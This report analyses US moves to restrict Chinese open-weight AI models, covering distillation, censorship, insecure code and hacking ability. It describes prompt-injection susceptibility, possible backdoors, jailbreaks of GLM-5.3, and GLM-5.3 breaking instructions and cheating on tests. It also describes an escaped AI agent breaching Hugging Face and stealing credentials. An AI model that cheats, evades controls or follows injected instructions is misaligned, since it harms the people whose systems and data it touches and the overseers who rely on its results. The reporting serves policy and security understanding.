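The chairmen's report, issued jointly by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China, compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment and DJI drones. These products were cheap and good enough, and they spread widely before the US government acted. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the network equipment. The chairmen expect AI to be harder to remove, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without revealing its origin. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer identified the original.

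The chairmen consider this spread a deliberate Chinese strategy. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds and subsidised computing help developers sustain heavy losses. The chairmen argue that the terms become stricter once customers depend on the models, and they cite new licences that require some large users to negotiate separately. They also found that a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility required DeepSeek. Finally, they worry that anyone can download a model that is good at hacking and strip its safeguards.

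The companies the lawmakers investigated used Chinese models heavily, but not all of them depended on them. Airbnb's Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash thought it could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. A downloaded model keeps working even if its maker changes the licence for later versions, so Beijing would have more influence over companies that need the newest models than over those that can keep using the ones they have. The comparison with Huawei is most convincing for products like Composer 2, whose customers may not know which model they are using.

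### The subreddit's answers

Members of r/LocalLLaMA mostly saw the July reports as an attempt to protect American companies. The thread "US gov't lobbied by major US labs is about to ban open source models" had a score of 1,286 on 21 July 2026, according to AI Signal's *AI Reddit Digest* (2026). Its title overstated the reporting by Axios, which had described signs of a possible ban, mainly by indirect means, and only on Chinese or other foreign models. A thread from 20 July with a more accurate title, about renewed efforts "to implement de facto bans on foreign open-source models", scored 648.

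The claim about lobbying had a firmer basis. One of Axios' sources said that leading labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. *The New York Times* later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. The AINews issue of 27 July gave a thread about that story an activity figure of 1,470, and the top comments mocked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for publicly supporting open models. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both have a role. Anthropic's denial concerned a ban on open weights in general, so it doesn't rule out lobbying against particular Chinese companies. A commercial motive is a reason to check the companies' evidence, but it doesn't make the chairmen's concerns wrong.

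Members also argued that a ban would hurt Americans. In a thread that scored 1,240 on 21 July, Delangue said that banning open models would harm defenders against cyberattacks ten times more than attackers. Hugging Face had just used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after hosted American models refused to help. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) opposed an outright ban partly for this reason, and added that the Chinese models were cheaper and let companies keep sensitive data on their own hardware. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, made a similar point about cost when the House committees questioned DoorDash (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026).

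How much members would lose depends on which models a ban covered. Most home users would lose little if Kimi K3 were banned, because it takes up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. One member complained that it was the first leading open model that would not run even on a 512-gigabyte Mac Studio. A ban on Alibaba's models would take away the 27-billion-parameter Qwen that many members use daily, leaving Gemma and gpt-oss as the main American substitutes. In a 21 July thread with a score of 372, the poster complained that OpenAI had released no general-purpose successor to gpt-oss in 350 days. The House chairmen want a national effort to build American open models, which would answer this complaint if it produced small ones. Beam, which the American company Reflection AI released in October, has 501 billion parameters and would need about 250 gigabytes at 4 bits.

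### Whether a ban could be enforced

Commenters in the thread on de facto bans also discussed how the government might enforce them and how users might get around them. The government can restrict a hosted model through the company that runs it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No company can disable published weights this way, because the copies are on other people's machines.

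The Entity List restricts what Americans may export to a company but does not in itself forbid them to use a file the company gives away. It is therefore a weaker tool than Axios implied when it reported that a designation would "effectively cut off" American access. Zhipu is already on the list, and Hugging Face still ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own servers. A designation might nonetheless deter cautious businesses.

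Most of the proposals would in any case apply to organisations that are easier to police than home users:

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Effect on someone running a model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's import ban | Americans and American organisations | Downloading could become a crime |
| Entity List designation | Exporters to the listed company | No direct effect; some companies might stop offering the model |
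| Liability for hosts | US companies that host Chinese models | None on local use, but hosted versions could become scarce or expensive |
| Ban on cloud companies' dealings with the developers | US cloud companies | The same |
| Federal purchasing bans | Agencies, contractors and their software suppliers | None outside government work |
| Disclosure on websites | Companies that use Chinese models | None |

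Members are right that the government could hardly remove the models from home computers, but a rule for cloud companies could still greatly reduce commercial use. It would also affect members who use the largest models through services such as OpenRouter. If the rule covered websites that distribute weights, it would affect home users too, because one of those websites, Hugging Face, belongs to an American company. Copies would remain available elsewhere, but members in the study by Lee and colleagues predicted that people would then turn to less secure downloads.

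Restrictions would also be hard to apply to quantized and retrained versions. The Senate's draft defence bill would cover them, but Composer 2 shows that even the users of a commercial product may not know which model it is built on. The House chairmen recommend solving this with an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Gupta and Reddie were sceptical of a similar idea for ordinary software because, years after the US had required such lists, the government and companies still struggled to trace where code came from.

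### Distillation

Distillation became the main official complaint against the Chinese companies because it gave the government a reason to act against them without opposing open models. The dispute is about training on the answers of a competitor's model when the terms of use forbid it, not about developers distilling their own models, as DeepSeek did with R1.

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. According to the advisory, the companies sent requests through cloud providers, resellers that hide the user's identity,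 and proxy services that get around geographic restrictions. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. The agencies emphasized the extraction of chains of thought, a model's written reasoning, and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

In October, Anthropic reported similar attempts against its Claude models. It said it had stopped users from editing conversation history, a trick for extracting reasoning, and had built a system to detect bulk extraction. Zhou reports that these measures cut the number of reasoning tokens that could be extracted by 90% to 99%, and that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts. The defences also cost the company revenue and risked disrupting legitimate customers.

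Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is a standard technique, but this defence doesn't answer the allegation about proxies and disguised accounts. The Chinese embassy in Washington said in response to the disclosure plan that it opposed the politicisation of trade and technology.

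Members of the subreddit had dismissed OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek in January 2025 as a tactic against a competitor. In July 2026 a member posted "Unpopular(?) opinion. The distillation claim is overblown.", which had a score of 269 on the 21st, far less than the threads about bans. The poster argued from a comparison of which models prefer which other models' answers. GPT models did not favour their own, and the poster thought the pattern was inconsistent with simple copying. This is weak evidence against distillation, because a model can learn from another's answers without coming to prefer them.

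People in a better position to know also doubt that distillation explains Kimi K3. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that its performance could not "be explained away by distillation", although OpenAI would benefit from the opposite conclusion. Uren reports that Nathan Lambert considers the effect overstated and expects it to shrink as training methods change. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Pretraining a large model takes trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens from American models would matter mostly in the later stages, when a model learns to reason and use tools. Moonshot's technical report doesn't give the number of tokens used to train K3, so the share of copied data is hard for outsiders to estimate.

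Anthropic's defences may eventually show whether the agencies are right about the importance of distillation. If they are, Chinese progress should slow as extraction gets harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that delays were likely, partly because of new chip restrictions. Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to twelve or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power. Because both pressures are acting at once, a slower release schedule would not show which one caused it.

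### Limits from Beijing

The Chinese government, unlike the US government, can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. According to reports in July 2026, it was considering limits on foreign access to its companies' best models. Uren thought it would not long tolerate the free release of powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. The companies' commitment to openness may also be temporary. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in November 2025 that the company needed to be open "right now" so that people would use its models.

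On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the highest-ranked models as a main target, which suggests the rules would affect flagships like Kimi K3 more than the small models that members run at home.

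The ministries presented the draft as routine and not directed at any country (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*). The final catalogue was still pending in late October, although companies already had to register some transfers in advance. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download that month.

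The draft covers models that contain restricted technology when they are deployed abroad, but exempts access through an API, which lets customers send prompts to a hosted model (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). If the ministries treat publishing weights as an export, Chinese companies could keep selling access to their best models but would no longer be free to give them away. Members could keep the models they had already downloaded, but would have to use later flagship models through a provider's servers.

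## Whether locally run Chinese models are a security risk

Supporters of restrictions warn that Chinese models could send data to China, behave in hidden ways and help hackers. Running a model on one's own hardware instead of a provider's servers nearly removes the first risk, but it does not change what the model learned in training, and hackers can run models locally too.

### Data leaving the country

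Members usually answer that a model on their own computer sends nothing to its maker. They are right about the model itself. Weights are only numbers that a program such as llama.cpp reads, so they cannot open a connection on their own. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which favours restrictions, accepts that no data flows to China when a model runs entirely on American hardware.

A Chinese company's app sends each prompt to the company's servers. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, 2026) analyzes intercepted traffic from five services, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. It reports filters on users' questions, search results and the models' answers. Some services sent a nearly complete answer to the user's device before blocking it.

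Chinese models hosted by other companies fall between these cases. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* warns that the programming tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Zhipu's models, so "Chinese systems" may process millions of fragments of American code each day. The code reaches China only if the tool sends it to servers there. If an American company runs the weights in its own data centre, users have to trust that company, as they would with any hosted model.

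Running a model locally still carries some risk. Developers often publish weights together with code, and some older file formats can run code as soon as a program opens them. Many members also download versions that a third party has repackaged. They can reduce the risk by using formats that hold only data and by not running bundled code.

An agent with internet access is harder to secure. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document, and the model may follow them and send private files to the attacker. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models for this weakness. It found agents based on DeepSeek 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on American models, but it considered GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. Users can limit the damage from any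 model by restricting what the agent can read and which sites it can contact.

### Censorship and insecure code

Running a model locally removes a hosted service's filters but not the political censorship in the weights. Members test for this censorship. One reported that Qwen3-30B had failed and asked what other checks people used, according to *Is AI Truly Ignorant, or Just Pretending?* (Lee, 2026). Others see little practical harm. *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, a hands-on test from 2024, said the issue hadn't been "much of a practical concern" until then.

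*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net, 2026) examines measurements that two companies published in October 2026. One of them, Interpretic AI, put 145 political questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese and had another language model judge the answers. The judge marked 98 of the 113 answers on sensitive subjects as censored (86.7%), compared with 4 (3.5%) for a version of the model that Interpretic had modified. Interpretic did not name the judge or say whether anyone had checked its decisions by hand.

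The figure for English is probably lower. In the academic paper that the questions came from, every model tested refused more often in Chinese than in English. But the difference between Chinese models and other models was larger than the difference between languages, and in 2025 the research project SpeechMap found censorship in Qwen3's English answers.

A slanted answer may be harder to notice than a refusal. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) found that Qwen3 models tend to give positive information about anything related to China. When a tester asked Qwen 2 about a woman found chained in Xuzhou, a notorious human rights case, it refused to answer in English and made up a story in Chinese. The problem extends beyond Chinese affairs. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states.

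Hirundo's measurements matter more for members who use Qwen mainly to write code. The company repeatedly asked Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct to write the same web service, with user registration, login and storage of private text, changing only the sentence in the developer's instructions that named the client. It then tested the programs with BaxBench, a public security benchmark, and counted a program as exploitable if at least one standard attack succeeded.

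| Clients compared | What Hirundo counted | Result for the first client | Result for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence contractor and Chinese defence contractor | Exploitable programs | 70% | 59% |
| US defence contractor and neutral client, with security instructions added | Exploitable programs | 74% | 59% |
| Hong Kong pro-democracy group and neutral client | Programs that let any logged-in user read everyone's private data | Nearly half | About a third |

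Hirundo's statistical tests suggest that these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the company tested only one model on one task, which it
 had picked because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. It also chose the US and Hong Kong clients as extreme cases. A member who never mentions a client would probably get results closer to the neutral ones, which are still bad enough to justify checking the code.

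Both companies publish modified versions of Qwen, and Hirundo evaluates and repairs models for customers, so both benefit from finding faults in the original. By 1 November anoni.net had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team. The security company CrowdStrike had reported a similar effect in DeepSeek-R1, which makes Hirundo's result more plausible. Prompts on subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive raised the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities by up to half. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* gives the baseline as 19%, so the highest rate was a little under 30%.

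### Backdoors and "uncensored" versions

Neither result proves sabotage. Hirundo says it cannot tell whether anyone put the gap into Qwen on purpose, and political training may have affected the model's code by accident. With a backdoor, a developer deliberately trains a model to behave normally until a particular phrase, date or type of user appears in the prompt, and then to do something harmful, such as writing a weak password check.

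Anyone can inspect the weights, but nobody can yet work out from them everything a model will do. Testers can try many prompts and still miss one that triggers hidden behavior. Willison (2025) argued that because the training data is secret, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model adds backdoors to the code it writes. Google and OpenAI don't publish the training data for Gemma and gpt-oss either, so the argument for treating Chinese models differently is mainly about who could pressure the developer. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* compares Chinese models to Kaspersky's antivirus software, which the US banned in 2024 because Russian law could force the company to help Russian intelligence services.

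The harm a backdoor could do depends on how someone uses the model. In a chat on an offline computer, it could only produce a bad answer, but in an agent that has access to passwords and publishes code, it could do far more damage.

The "uncensored" versions that members share solve only part of this. A post on the subreddit presented a version of Qwen 3.6 27B from a project called Apostate, which had cut the model's refusal rate from 92% to 7.6%, according to PulseAugur's *Qwen 3.6 27B model modified to reduce safety alignment*. Other developers focus on political censorship. For *ReAligned Qwen3.5 2B*, they put questions on censored subjects to the original model, discarded those it answered acceptably, and retrained it on the rest. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) describes versions that answer political questions but still refuse harmful requests.

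Interpretic itself warns that a model that no longer refuses may still give false answers. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights*, a study of Qwen3.5-9B, found that the wrong edit can make the model deny events or produce propaganda. Hirundo's modified version no longer had the three gaps in the table, but one significant gap remained in another comparison between the US contractor and the neutral client. None of these edits can remove a backdoor that nobody has found, and whoever makes the edit could add one.

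### Help for hackers

Open weights also let hackers work without a provider watching. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help build exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. CAISI also noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI later scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets through the steps of building an exploit. That was higher than GLM-5.2's score.

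On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay, and Z.ai then published it under an MIT licence (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). The model has 320 billion parameters and needs about 160 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits, which is too much for most home computers, but a criminal group could run it on a rented server.

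Anthropic had restricted its own Claude Mythos Preview in April because of similar abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the models for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never succeeded against the protected Claude models. GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The security company Irregular also saw it complete multistage attacks, but the model sometimes broke its instructions and cheated to get correct answers (Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*), so testers have to check how it earned a score.

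Users on the subreddit usually reply that attackers will find tools anyway. Uren took a similar view in June, when the cybersecurity agencies of the US, the UK and three allies told organisations to prepare for faster attacks. He thought the agencies no longer believed that anyone could keep such abilities out of the wrong hands. Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert considered this a point against banning open models.

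Later evidence weakens Lambert's point. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. This shows that attackers do use open models, but the resold access supports the members' view that they have alternatives. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

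The members' reply also overlooks that defenders can use the time before open models catch up with closed ones. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gave a similar figure in October. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became public. A ban on using Chinese models in the United States would do little to preserve this delay, because attackers abroad could still download them.

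### The breach at Hugging Face

Members' best example of a Chinese model helping defenders comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). An autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems with a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's dataset processing to run code on one of its machines. Over a weekend, the agent collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal clusters. It reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered public models.

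Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Investigators then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The investigators instead ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and reconstructed the attack in hours, work that would usually take days. Running the model locally also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider.

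At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) attributes the break-in to an OpenAI model that had escaped the controls on a test. A Chinese model helped to investigate the attack. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* calls the episode a clear example of how open models make defence easier.

The example is a good argument for open weights but a weaker one for Chinese models in particular. The investigators needed a capable model they could run themselves, and CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. An equally good American model might have worked as well. Hosted providers could also give security teams special access, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for organisations that register. Hugging Face wrote that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on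 hosted models", and advised defenders to vet a model and have it ready before an attack. One breach can't support the claim by Hugging Face's chief executive that a ban would hurt defenders ten times more than attackers.

Smaller organisations may not have the hardware. One commenter below the disclosure asked whether Qwen 3.6 27B would be enough to analyse such an attack. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four of Nvidia's small Spark computers. The disclosure did not compare models, so it does not show whether a model that fits on one graphics card could do this analysis.

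### Testing instead of banning

*Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes that the US test every sufficiently capable model, whatever its country of origin, for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Developers could offer a model in the US only if it passed, and the government could withdraw it if later tests revealed a flaw. China already requires developers to submit models for review before offering them to the public there, although its review focuses on political content.

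*Test, Standardize, Restrict* also begins with testing but is much less favourable to Chinese developers. It proposes that the government publish test results and develop standards, which cloud companies and large customers would adopt voluntarily at first. Restrictions on particular developers, models or uses would follow. The article estimates that regular evaluations would cost $60 million a year and predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to passing. The standards would also measure a model's alignment with a foreign adversary's ideology. That would address the evidence of censorship, but a home user who only wants working code might lose access to a model because of its answers about Taiwan.

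Either plan would depend on a faster and more open testing agency. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. It published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK within days. Private companies have not made up for these delays. Microsoft once said it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it, but it now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, and leaves that work to the customer.

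*Regulate, Don't Ban* acknowledges that China might refuse to cooperate, though CAISI could still test any weights that a company publishes. A harder problem is that users can change an open-weight model after it has passed testing. They can remove the safeguards that the testers examined, and the thousands of retrained and quantized versions of Qwen may each behave differently from the original. Withdrawing a model would not remove the copies on home computers, but published test results would still help their owners decide which models to trust with their files and passwords.
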